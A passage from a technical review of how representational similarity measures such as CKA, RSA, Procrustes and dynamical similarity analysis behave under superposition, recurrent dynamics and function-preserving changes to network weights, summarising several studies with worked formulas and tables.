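1. tr(GH) equals the sum of the squared entries of BAᵀ. There are m² entries, and each is a sum of n independent products with an average square of n. The total is m²n.
2. tr(G²) equals the sum of the squared entries of AAᵀ. The m diagonal entries have an average square of n² + 2n, and the m(m − 1) others have an average square of n. The total is mn(m + n + 1).
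3. The ratio is m/(m + n + 1), or about m/(m + n).

This is the earlier formula for random data, p/(n + p), with features in place of inputs.

### A reversed ranking

If the networks share only some of their features, only the shared ones contribute to the numerator. For two networks with equal numbers of features, this multiplies the score by the proportion they share. A linear regression from one network to the other explains about m/n of the variance when all the features are shared, and the same multiplier applies. With 1,000 features per network, the expected scores are:

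| Neurons per network | Features shared | Linear CKA or RSA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 100 | Half | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 500 | All | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 500 | Half | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Two 100-neuron networks with identical features have a similarity score of 100/1,101, or 0.09. Two 500-neuron networks that share only half of their features score higher, at 0.17. With 500 neurons, sharing 27 per cent of the features would be enough to match the identical pair's score.

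The smaller networks may not have lost any information. With ten features active at once, 100 neurons is more than twice k ln(n/k), so it may well be possible to recover the features exactly. Debiased CKA wouldn't correct the ranking, because debiasing corrects for a limited number of inputs and the derivation already assumes unlimited inputs.

The scores rank the pairs correctly within each width, but they can mislead when researchers compare them across widths to ask whether larger models are more alike. Liu and colleagues suggest that reports of higher similarity between larger models may partly reflect less compression. That explanation requires the number of features to grow more slowly than the number of neurons, which nobody has measured. It also implies that debiased scores should rise with size, but Gröger and colleagues found no rise with capability when they compared vision and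 language models.

Liu and colleagues don't consider the measures flawed, but say they capture only linear similarity between activations. This similarity can be worth measuring because the way a network packs features affects what it gets wrong. The neuron that stores z₁ − z₂ misses both features when they occur together. Another network might pair the first feature with a third one, and it would then fail on different inputs. A low CKA between these networks reflects a real difference in packing, but it doesn't show that they encode different features.

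### Simulations with known features

Liu and colleagues checked the formulas by packing n = 1,000 features with random matrices. They used 16,384 inputs, between 2 and 64 active features (k) per input, and 200 pairs of matrices for each setting. CKA, RSA and linear regression all closely followed the predictions, and scores stayed low even where recovery should be possible. For example, with five times k ln(n/k) neurons, the formula gives a CKA of only 0.06 for two active features (62 neurons) and 0.47 for 64 active features (880 neurons).

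They also simulated networks of unequal width that shared between 70 and 100 per cent of their features, and the ranking reversed there too. Suppose 50 of each network's 1,000 features are active and one network has 449 neurons. The formula gives it a CKA of 0.20 with a 150-neuron network that has all the same features, but 0.22 with another 449-neuron network that shares only 70 per cent of them.

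Random matrices are a limited test because real networks learn their packing, and a guarantee that recovery is possible doesn't provide a practical decoder. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the packing matrix together with a decoder to reconstruct 1,024 known features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. They trained pairs from different seeds and averaged the results over 50 seeds. As they reduced the number of neurons, linear regression between the two sets of activations explained less of the variance. When they instead predicted the second network's activations from the features decoded from the first, the score stayed near 1 until there were too few neurons to recover the features.

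This confirms that the information was still there, but the second comparison checks for shared features in only one direction. It tests whether the first network's features are sufficient to predict the second network's activations, so a first network with many extra features would also pass.

With a real network, researchers don't have the true features to train a decoder on. They can instead train a sparse autoencoder on the activations alone, and it learns to represent each activation vector using a few features from a large set. In the simulations, sparse autoencoders recovered part of the lost similarity, but they were set to the true number of features and the true number active at once, neither of which is known for a real network.

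### Pretrained models

Liu and colleagues then compared layers of two pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINO, on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders on 40,000 of the photographs and tested them on the rest. Each autoencoder had twice as many features as its layer had neurons, with 64 active at a time. Across 630 pairs of layers, linear predictions from autoencoder features generally correlated better with the target activations than predictions from raw activations did. The abstract also mentions language models, but the paper describes experiments only on vision models.

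This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the training objective favored the result. Liu and colleagues trained the two autoencoders in each pair together and required the features from each layer to reconstruct both layers' activations. The features, unlike the raw activations, were therefore trained to predict the other layer. An autoencoder's encoder is also nonlinear, so it might predict better than a linear fit even if neither layer were in superposition. A nonlinear map trained on the same objective without the sparsity requirement would be a useful control. The 630 pairs also seem to include many from within one model, since 630 is the number of pairs among 36 layers.

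### Matching neurons

Packing has a larger effect on measures that match individual neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) analyzes measures that pair the neurons of two networks and average the correlations within pairs. If one network has a neuron for each feature and the other has neurons that each mix three features equally, the best possible correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If one network's neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best possible correlation is 0.5.

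Longon and colleagues trained small networks to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks trained from different seeds packed their shared features differently, and almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. With 16 or 32 neurons, matching autoencoder features instead of neurons raised the scores sharply. With 32, where both networks encoded nearly all the features, the score approached 1. With 8 neurons the score fell, possibly because the two networks had few features in common.

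They repeated the comparison on pairs of ImageNet classifiers trained from different seeds. Autoencoder features raised the matching score at both layers tested in a vision transformer. In ResNet50, they raised it at a deep layer but lowered it at an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer may contain simpler features that need little disentangling, so the autoencoder's errors lowered the score more than disentangling raised it.

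An improvement in neuron matching doesn't prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in two neurons. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the feature directions remain perpendicular. CKA between the original and rotated versions is 1, but the best correlation between individual neurons is only 0.71. Any method that finds the original axes would raise the matching score, whether or not features outnumber neurons.

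Linear regression can undo a rotation, so it is a better test in this respect. Longon and colleagues found that autoencoder features from one network generally predicted the other network's neurons better than raw activations did. The features also predicted human brain responses to photographs better, by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the vision transformer in one person, with similar results in three others. But predicting one network's autoencoder features from the other's gave lower scores than using raw activations for both, except in the toy networks with 32 neurons. Longon and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate when both sides go through an autoencoder. They acknowledge that an autoencoder might also raise scores by constructing new representations instead of recovering the network's own features.

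### When networks pack features alike

The formula m/(m + n) assumes the two packings are independent, which is close to a worst case. If B is a rotated version of A, the Gram matrices are identical and CKA is 1, no matter how many features share each neuron. The size of the problem in real models therefore depends on how similarly they pack their features.

Some evidence suggests that training data can lead networks to pack features in similar ways. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to store class features in too few dimensions. Different seeds produced very different arrangements when the inputs were uncorrelated, but almost identical ones when neighboring classes tended to be active together. Liu and colleagues and Longon and colleagues generated the known features independently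 in their experiments, so the data did little to steer different networks toward the same packing.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output and compared the overlaps between the directions used to read out each class. Across seeds, the overlaps had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on four image datasets. With 100 classes packed into 20 dimensions, the correlation was 0.89. These directions come from the output weights, where the labels determine the features, so middle layers may be less consistent.

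Text has strong correlations too. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, and the months of the year formed a circle. Related words clustered strongly with 200 dimensions but less so with 800. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought the clusters back. Two networks trained on the same text may therefore pack it differently if their widths or training settings differ, and the ranking can reverse in these comparisons.

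The effect is also smaller when features have unequal variances or are correlated. Without assuming equal variances or uncorrelated features, the derivation for random packings gives an expected CKA of m/(m + γ + 1), where γ is the participation ratio of the features, roughly the number of directions that carry most of their variance. If 1,000 features have a participation ratio of 50, two networks with 100 neurons each would score 100/151, or 0.66, instead of 0.09. Easy features can take up much of a network's variance, so γ may be far smaller than the number of features. But the higher score would mostly reflect those dominant features and provide little information about the rest.

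### Errors in the recovered features

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing features instead of raw activations, as others have already done. For example, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proposed using sparse autoencoders to compare Transformers with Mambas, another type of language model. But the comparison can only be as good as the features, and there is no known list of a real model's features to check them against.

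Good reconstruction alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on synthetic activations with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions. The autoencoders were set to the correct number of features, with a target of 20 active at a time. Three common designs reconstructed 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one setting. The test was hard because k ln(n/k) is about 101 here, almost the same as the number of dimensions.

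Autoencoders trained on the same network's activations can also find different features. The research group EleutherAI matched the features of autoencoders trained from different seeds and found two groups, one that matched well and one that matched poorly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Autoencoders trained on two networks can therefore differ even when the networks are identical.

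Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoders for CLIP and DINO jointly, which forces them to use a common list of features but also builds in some of the agreement that the comparison is supposed to measure. A researcher who trains them separately can instead estimate the effect of autoencoder error by training two autoencoders on the same network from different seeds and comparing them in the same way as those from different networks. The resulting score is a realistic maximum. If two networks score close to it, the remaining difference may come entirely from the autoencoders.

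## Known sub-tasks in recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes its input one time step at a time. At each step, it computes its state hₜ, the list of all its neurons' activations, from its previous state and the current input xₜ, so hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Training shapes F, so the computation lies in how each state leads to the next as well as in which states occur. CKA doesn't directly capture how each state leads to the next, because researchers who apply it to a recurrent network treat each time step as another row of the activation matrix, and shuffling the rows of both networks' matrices in the same way leaves the score unchanged.

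For example, suppose network 1 halves its activity at every step, so that 1 becomes 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. Network 2 would keep its activity constant without input, but it receives inputs of −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, so its activity follows the same path. CKA and Procrustes therefore both show a perfect match, even though only network 2 retains information over time. A small disturbance would reveal the difference, because it would fade in network 1 but persist in network 2.

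### Different geometry, similar fixed points

Fixed points are one way to summarize the rule. They are the states at which the network would stay if its input stayed constant, and a fixed point is stable if activity returns to it after a small push. For *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with four architectures, two activation functions and 30 seeds per configuration. In one task, three inputs occasionally send a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network must keep outputting the latest pulse from each. A typical network stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points at the corners of a rough cube.

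SVCCA scores grouped these networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar results. To compare the fixed points, the researchers started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where the activity settled. The resulting tables of probabilities were very similar across architectures. But in a task that required adding up one noisy input while ignoring another, the fixed points differed by activation function, though not strongly by architecture.

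This comparison requires networks with equal numbers of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore discarded networks with an unusual number, less than 10 per cent of the total, which makes the rest look slightly more uniform. Their warning about geometry doesn't depend on this exclusion. In the adding task, SVCCA could rate a trained and an untrained network as more alike than two trained networks with different activation functions.

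### How dynamical similarity analysis works

The fixed-point method needs access to F, which nobody has for a brain. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen et al., 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which estimates the rule from recorded activity.

1. Extend each state with its recent past. The vector for time t holds the activations at t, t − τ, t − 2τ and so on. This delay embedding can make up for unrecorded neurons, and a nonlinear rule can become nearly linear in a space with enough dimensions.
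2. Reduce these long vectors to their r main directions. Call the result v(t).
3. Find the r × r matrix A that best predicts each vector from the one before, v(t + 1) ≈ A v(t). This is the estimated rule.
4. Repeat for the other network, and search for the rotation or reflection C that brings the two matrices closest together. The distance is min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖.

C appears twice because rotating the axes changes both the state that enters the rule and the state that comes out. For a single neuron with no delays and no input, A is a number. It is 0.5 if activity halves at each step and 1 if activity stays constant, and no rotation can make these two values equal.

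Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks on the pulse-memory task, where the earlier fixed-point results imply that the dynamics should match. A classifier could identify a network's architecture from Procrustes distances, but it did little better than chance with DSA distances. They also simulated three kinds of decision network with different fixed points, and tuned the inputs so that the networks' average paths were indistinguishable. DSA separated the three kinds almost perfectly, but Procrustes did not. DSA could do this because individual runs contained noise, which acts like the small disturbance in the example above. In a hand-built network whose stable states form a ring, bending the ring barely affected the DSA distance, but cutting it open into a line produced a large distance.

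### From sub-tasks to a predicted order

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks on up to 15 tasks and found that the networks reused dynamical motifs, which are patterns of activity organized around particular fixed points. For example, several tasks that involved remembering a direction shared one ring of fixed points. The researchers then tested whether a pretrained network could reuse its motifs to perform a new task, which was to see a direction, wait, and respond in the opposite direction. They adjusted only the weights of the input that signals which task to perform.

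Pretraining on both opposite responses and remembering a direction let networks learn about as quickly as pretraining on all 14 other tasks did. Networks with no pretraining on opposite responses learned slowly or failed to learn. Each condition had five networks.

Guilhot and colleagues turned this finding into a test of similarity measures. Their networks receive two noisy streams of numbers. The three sub-tasks are to report the stream with the higher average, report the one with the lower average, and report the higher one after a delay. The compound task, called Master, is to report the lower one after a delay.

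| Group | Pretraining | Weights trained on the Master task |
|---|---|---|
| Master | None | All |
| Full pretraining, unfrozen | All three sub-tasks | All |
| Full pretraining | All three sub-tasks | Input weights only |
| Partial pretraining | Some sub-tasks | Input weights only |
| Master, frozen | None | Input weights only |
| Untrained | None | None |

A good measure should place both fully pretrained groups closest to Master, partially pretrained networks further away, and untrained networks furthest. Guilhot and colleagues made no firm prediction for the frozen Master group.

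Each condition had 72 networks, one for every combination of two architectures, three activation functions, two sizes, two learning rates and three batch sizes. The researchers compared each network only with the Master network that had the same settings, so differences in activation function could not produce the result as they had in the 2019 study. They analyzed the 91 per cent of networks that reached 99 per cent accuracy on the Master task.

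### DSA follows the order

DSA put the groups in the expected order. The table gives p-values from tests of whether each group's distance from Master differed from the full-pretraining group's. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

| Group | DSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00000000025 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Master, frozen | 0.0003 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
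| Partial pretraining | 0.016 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Full pretraining, unfrozen | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

CKA and Procrustes could not separate even untrained networks from fully pretrained ones. DSA gave the same order when Guilhot and colleagues used the full-pretraining group as the reference instead of Master, with median dissimilarities of 0.271 for Master, 0.341 for partial pretraining and 0.600 for untrained networks.

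Most of that range separates trained from untrained networks. The difference between partial and full pretraining is a harder test of whether DSA detects sub-tasks, and it has weaker support. The p-value was 0.046 among networks with gated units, which control how much of the old state to keep, and 0.22 among the simpler recurrent networks. Splitting the sample makes a real difference harder to detect, so the second figure doesn't refute the result, but it does mean that the result depends on the pooled data.

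CKA and Procrustes also did better in another analysis of the same networks. When Guilhot and colleagues compared every training schedule with every other, the proportion of shared tasks explained 52 per cent of the variation in DSA, 40 per cent in Procrustes and 30 per cent in CKA. All three measures distinguished full, partial and no overlap to some extent, but none tracked gradual increases in partial overlap.

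Guilhot and colleagues also checked whether networks whose dynamics differed more also differed more in accuracy during training. Across 3,456 comparisons, DSA showed this relationship, while CKA and Procrustes showed a very weak one in the opposite direction. But accuracy differences explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in DSA, and the same networks appear in many of the comparisons.

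### Simulated attractors

All three measures did well on simpler simulated data. Guilhot and colleagues used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions can settle to a point or move chaotically, depending on the equations' settings. They sampled nine cases, each with one stable fixed point, two stable ones or two unstable ones. Average dissimilarity was higher between types than within them by 0.26 for DSA, 0.13 for Procrustes and 0.11 for CKA. These gaps are not directly comparable because the measures use different scales, but the between-type and within-type scores also overlapped less for DSA than for the other two.

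The researchers then added different noise to two copies of one attractor and reduced the noise in stages to a quarter of its original level. DSA changed by 0.017, Procrustes by 0.039 and CKA by 0.045. The researchers count the small change in DSA as robustness, even though DSA stayed further than the other two measures from zero, the correct dissimilarity between two copies of one attractor. As a second attractor gradually faded from one of the mixtures, dissimilarity fell almost linearly for every measure, with R² values of 0.99 for DSA, 0.97 for Procrustes and 0.96 for CKA.

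DSA also had an advantage in these tests because, while CKA and Procrustes had nothing to tune, Guilhot and colleagues tuned DSA's number of delays and the interval between them to do best on the attractors. They kept the same values for the trained networks, which makes that comparison fairer.

### How secure is the expected order?

The order is an extrapolation from Driscoll and colleagues' results, which showed that tasks share motifs within one network and that practice on the right parts speeds up learning. Guilhot and colleagues also needed separately trained networks to become more alike as their training shares more parts. That is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow. Some of Driscoll and colleagues' networks that lacked the opposite-response motif eventually built one by adjusting the task input alone, so a partially pretrained network that masters the compound task may have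 acquired the missing part too.

Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed one task's input into another's and tracked the fixed points. If the fixed points follow a smooth path, this shows that the two tasks share a motif. If the path breaks, the tasks may still share one, since another route between the inputs might be smooth.

Guilhot and colleagues weakened the test further by analyzing only the 200 steps during which the streams were present and leaving out the delay that follows. One of the sub-tasks differs from another only in that delay, so the analysis omits the period when its distinctive computation happens. The study also has no baseline for retraining. Each group has only one network per combination of settings, so 0.271 could be more or less than the distance between two Master networks that differ only in seed.

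Guilhot and colleagues trained 64 networks per condition using Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a state from step to step. DSA found no significant difference between untrained and fully pretrained networks in their distance from Master, and partially pretrained networks were closer to Master than fully pretrained ones. The researchers suggest that Mamba's internal dynamics are rich enough to solve simple tasks almost unchanged, with later layers doing most of the learning. But CKA and Procrustes separated the untrained and fully pretrained groups, with p-values below 10⁻²⁵. Either training changed the geometry but not the dynamics, or DSA missed a change in the dynamics. Guilhot and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and an independent check, such as fixed-point analysis of the same networks, could help settle it.

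The networks trained on Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks would suit a stricter version of the test. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* already uses them as simulated data to evaluate models of neural activity, because fixed-point analysis can show how their dynamics change between phases of a task.

### Settings and outside input

DSA's results can depend on its settings. Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delays at intervals of six steps, so each vector covers at least 192 of the 200 steps. That leaves at most eight successive vectors per trial from which to estimate the rule. They report that other settings changed the numbers but not the overall pattern. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) reports that, with optimal settings, DSA could separate systems with matched average paths and noise correlations, but that it does not distinguish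 systems by their level of noise.

A more basic problem is that DSA assumes a system runs without outside input. Without noise, it would estimate a multiplier of 0.5 for both networks in the example with identical paths, and so fail to distinguish the one that forgets from the one that remembers. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fitting two matrices in the equation x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where A describes the network's own dynamics and B the effect of the input u. It then compares the networks' sequences B, AB, A²B and so on, which give an input's effect on the state after one step, two steps, three steps and so on.

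*InputDSA* tested the method on simulated networks built from two versions of the internal dynamics (A) and two versions of how inputs drive activity (B), with only 2 of 20 dimensions observed. In a sample run, DSA scored 0.6 and InputDSA 0.94 on how cleanly their distances grouped networks with the same A, where 1 is perfect. Separating A from B can also change a conclusion about trained networks. Huang and Rajan (2026), in a summary of *InputDSA*, describe simulated flies that learned to track an odor to its source. The five best and five worst trackers differed in how inputs drove their activity, but not significantly in their internal dynamics.

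The sub-task test measured activity while noisy inputs were arriving, and several of the groups learned the Master task only through their input weights. DSA may therefore have measured differences in how the input drove the networks as well as in their recurrent dynamics. Running InputDSA on the same networks would separate the two.

### Are rotations enough?

Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as a measure of how far two systems are from being conjugate. Two systems with rules f and g are conjugate if some relabeling h of their states satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), so that taking a step and then relabeling gives the same result as relabeling and then taking a step. A relabeling can stretch and bend the space of states, but DSA aligns the fitted matrices using only rotations and reflections. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) prove in *Beyond DSA* that the existence of such an alignment is neither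 necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

To show that conjugate systems can look different, they took a simple system that moves a fixed proportion of the way toward a resting point at each step and rewrote it in increasingly wavy coordinates. The dynamics never changed, so the distance should have stayed near zero. The DSA distance, scaled for the size of the matrices, rose to between 0.5 and 0.8. Their own measure, which allows only alignments that come from a relabeling of states, never exceeded about 0.08. Bending the ring in Ostrow and colleagues' test had not affected DSA, but evidently some changes of this kind do.

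Their example of the opposite error is theoretical. One system moves along an endless sequence made up of two symbols, and another along a sequence made up of three. The infinite operators that DSA approximates match perfectly under a generalized rotation. But 2ⁿ sequences repeat every n steps in the first system and 3ⁿ in the second, so no relabeling can turn one system into the other.

Godara and colleagues' measure is not yet a practical replacement, because they gave it a family of relabelings that included the correct one, and nobody has such a family for two trained networks. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) describes another approach, which learns a nonlinear change of coordinates between the systems. Guilhot and colleagues name an earlier version as a candidate for their test but did not try it. Ostrow and colleagues mention a simpler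 option, letting C be any invertible matrix, although the measure would then no longer be a true distance. This would allow stretching, but it would also make more unrelated systems look alike, as happens when CCA compares static representations, because CCA also allows invertible maps.

These limits matter most when researchers compare a model with a brain. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) introduces a faster version of the method for large comparisons and proposes using dynamical similarity scores to check whether a recurrent network computes in the same way as the motor cortex. A high score would be better evidence of this than matching geometry alone, but systems that are not conjugate can also score high. A low score could also result from different inputs or coordinates.

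## Networks with the same function and different representations

Two networks can compute the same function and have very different hidden representations, so a low similarity score doesn't show that they solve a problem differently. The clearest case is the two-layer linear network, whose equations have exact solutions.

### Changing the representation but not the output

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations h = W₁x, then multiplies h by a matrix W₂ to get the output. Let Q be any invertible matrix.

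1. Replace W₁ by QW₁. The hidden activations become Qh.
2. Replace W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The output is W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x, the same as before for every possible input.
3. The inner product of two inputs' hidden activations was hᵢᵀhⱼ and is now hᵢᵀQᵀQhⱼ. If the inputs use the whole hidden space, all these inner products stay the same only when Q is a rotation or reflection.

CKA stays the same when Q is a rotation or a uniform scaling, but other choices of Q can change it. Suppose the hidden layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons, each with a variance of 1, and Q multiplies one neuron's activation by 10, raising its variance to 100. The numerator of CKA is 99 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 199, and the denominator is √100 × √(99 + 100²), or about 1,005. CKA between the original and transformed layers is therefore 0.20.

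Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights to the second layer are zero also changes the representation. The table compares these edits, none of which affects the output.

| Measure | One neuron multiplied by 10 | One neuron divided by 10 | Ignored neuron added, variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.20 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| s (from Procrustes) | 0.77 | 0.996 | 0.71 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
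| Linear regression (edited predicted from original) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

These edits preserve every output exactly, whereas Davari and colleagues' edits kept classes separable. If a different neuron were multiplied by 10 in each of two copies of the network, CKA between the copies would be only 0.03.

### Solutions that fix the representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive formulas for all the weights that minimize a two-layer linear network's training error. They divide these solutions into four families, according to what else they minimize. In the table, X is the matrix of training inputs, one per column.

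| Family | Also minimizes | Inner products between hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

The least-squares condition restricts only the product W₂W₁, which Q does not change. The last two conditions restrict each layer separately. If a hidden direction has a strength of 1 in both layers, it adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the weight norm. Multiplying it by 10 in the first layer and dividing it by 10 in the second raises this to 100 + 0.01 = 100.01. A rotation does not change the norm, so the minimum-norm solutions are unique up to rotation, which does not affect CKA.

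To show how much freedom the other families have, Braun and colleagues trained a network to place 16 items in a hierarchy, in which a pea, for example, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable. They found a solution whose hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, items closer in the hierarchy had more similar representations. The minimum-weight-norm solution mixed the hierarchy with similarities between the inputs. Two networks with the same function can therefore score below 1 even if both have unique representations, because minimizing the representation norm gives different representations from minimizing the weight norm.

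### A random walk among solutions

Braun and colleagues also compared networks while moving them step by step through the sets of solutions. RSA scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, but scores that involved a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function.

Linear regression scores were slightly higher on average between networks with the same function, but they depended more on the solution family. When the functions differed, prediction worked best from a least-squares solution and worst from a minimum-weight-norm one. Least-squares solutions can retain parts of the input that the task doesn't need, which gives the regression more information to predict from.

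The simulations probably exaggerate both effects. They used four inputs and 16 hidden neurons, so a representation with four independent rows could predict any target exactly, as in the theorem about wide layers. With four inputs, RSA also correlated only six pairwise distances. The proof that least-squares solutions don't determine the representation doesn't depend on these choices.

### Robustness to noise

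If many representations serve the same function, some other advantage may explain why networks often learn ones that reflect the task. Braun and colleagues tested three possible advantages.

Accuracy on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, so it is the same for every choice of Q. So is robustness to input noise, because independent noise adds an expected error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which every least-squares solution minimizes.

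Robustness to noise in the weights depends on the hidden representation. An error in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activations before it reaches the output, and an error in W₁ is multiplied by W₂. With suitably scaled noise in each layer, the expected loss grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Only minimum-representation-norm solutions minimize this sum, so the networks most robust to weight noise must have the task-specific representation.

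This result assumes that the noise in a weight doesn't depend on the weight's size. If noise grew in proportion to each weight, multiplying a neuron by 10 wouldn't affect robustness, because the smaller weights in the second layer would offset the larger errors from the first. Networks that are only fairly robust also have some freedom in how they represent the function.

### Nonlinear networks

Braun and colleagues repeated the demonstration on a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. It had 1,024 hidden neurons with the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The researchers altered the hidden activations for 1,024 images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

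They also rescaled neurons, added neurons whose output is ignored, or duplicated neurons and halved the outgoing weights, all of which preserved the network's output exactly. None of these changes made the network more sensitive to input noise, but all made it more sensitive to weight noise, which agrees with the linear theory. Duplication increased sensitivity to weight noise the least because errors in the two copies partly average out.

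*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of changes that preserve the output affects the representation only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. For ReLU and similar activation functions, the range of possible RSA scores between such a network and any fixed reference grows with the network's width until it reaches a limit, which doesn't depend on the function the network computes.

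When the number of test inputs is at most the number of input dimensions plus one, as is often the case with images, the limiting range of the score is usually from almost −1 to almost 1. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach this range, or 4,949 for 100 images. But a single ignored neuron with large activations can change the score a great deal.

Choosing the smallest weights removes much of the freedom to vary a network's representations without changing its function. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, all minimum-weight-norm versions of a network have the same inner products between representations at any sufficient width. Neurons that the output doesn't depend on no longer affect these inner products, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

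### When similar representations imply similar function

Braun and colleagues also point out that networks with identical hidden representations can compute different functions, because their second layers can differ. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use a different definition of function in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, and prove that under it, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity.

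Almudévar and Ortega call two representations similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does, and functionally similar for a task if each contains all the other's information about the correct answer. Function here means what the best possible readout could do, not what a network's own second layer does. If the input determines the answer, similar representations are also functionally similar. The converse fails because two networks can keep the same information about the answer but discard different irrelevant details.

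Almudévar and Ortega limit the maps allowed between two representations, for example to rotations with uniform scaling. They compute the share of variance that the best allowed map explains in each direction and use the lower value as the similarity score. To measure functional similarity, they feed the translated activations into the rest of the other network and compare the resulting accuracy with that network's normal accuracy. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 vision models, the probability of keeping more than 95 per cent of normal accuracy approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept their accuracy.

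Almudévar and Ortega found that CKA correlated closely with the rotation-and-scaling score (R² = 0.94), though they tested this only on fully connected networks. When one neuron in 100 is multiplied by 10, however, CKA is 0.20 and the rotation-and-scaling score is 0.60.

The guarantee also applies only to perfect similarity, so it doesn't cover a CKA of 0.95. CKA can stay high while a representation loses much of its useful information, as in the deletion test on BERT. A low CKA is even weaker evidence about function than a high one.

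### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

In 2024, Cao and Yamins proposed that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should be more alike. They called this the contravariance principle. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems about networks with no redundant neurons.

Their first theorem assumes that two networks' activations match up to a linear map and a constant shift, both before and after a nonlinear step. With ReLU, the next layer's activity bends wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. A linear map can stretch the activity but cannot create or remove a bend, so the bends must occur in the same places in both networks. Individual neurons must therefore match, apart from their scale. If a task requires at least 600 neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 60 per cent of the layer's neurons match.

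By the second theorem, if two networks match at their final layer and have no redundant neurons, their earlier layers almost always match too. An approximate version allows a small mismatch at the final layer, but the possible error can grow at each earlier layer. If it doubled at each of five layers, the bound on the squared error would grow 1,024-fold. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate the actual growth for standard architectures.

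Theiss and colleagues object that networks usually have more neurons than their task requires, and that model size tends to grow with task difficulty, so the set of possible solutions need not shrink as tasks get harder. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have many redundant weights but still use most neurons in a layer, and that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't show that any particular network is minimal. The large image classifiers with block structure evidently weren't minimal, since they lost little accuracy when researchers deleted some of their units.

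Even if the theorems apply, they don't guarantee a high CKA. They allow each ReLU neuron its own scale, so the neurons in the network with one neuron multiplied by 10 still match the original neurons one to one. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that duplication and unequal scaling can dominate CKA and RSA scores, and they propose removing these effects before comparing networks. Their result about individual neurons also excludes the transformer residual stream, where researchers often compute CKA for language models.

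Yamins and Nayebi predict that linear regression will track behavior better than CKA or RSA among networks that perform well. An earlier comparison by Bo and colleagues found the opposite, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to the many random or poorly performing networks it included. Nobody has yet tested the prediction on high-performing networks alone.

### Symmetries in the stimuli

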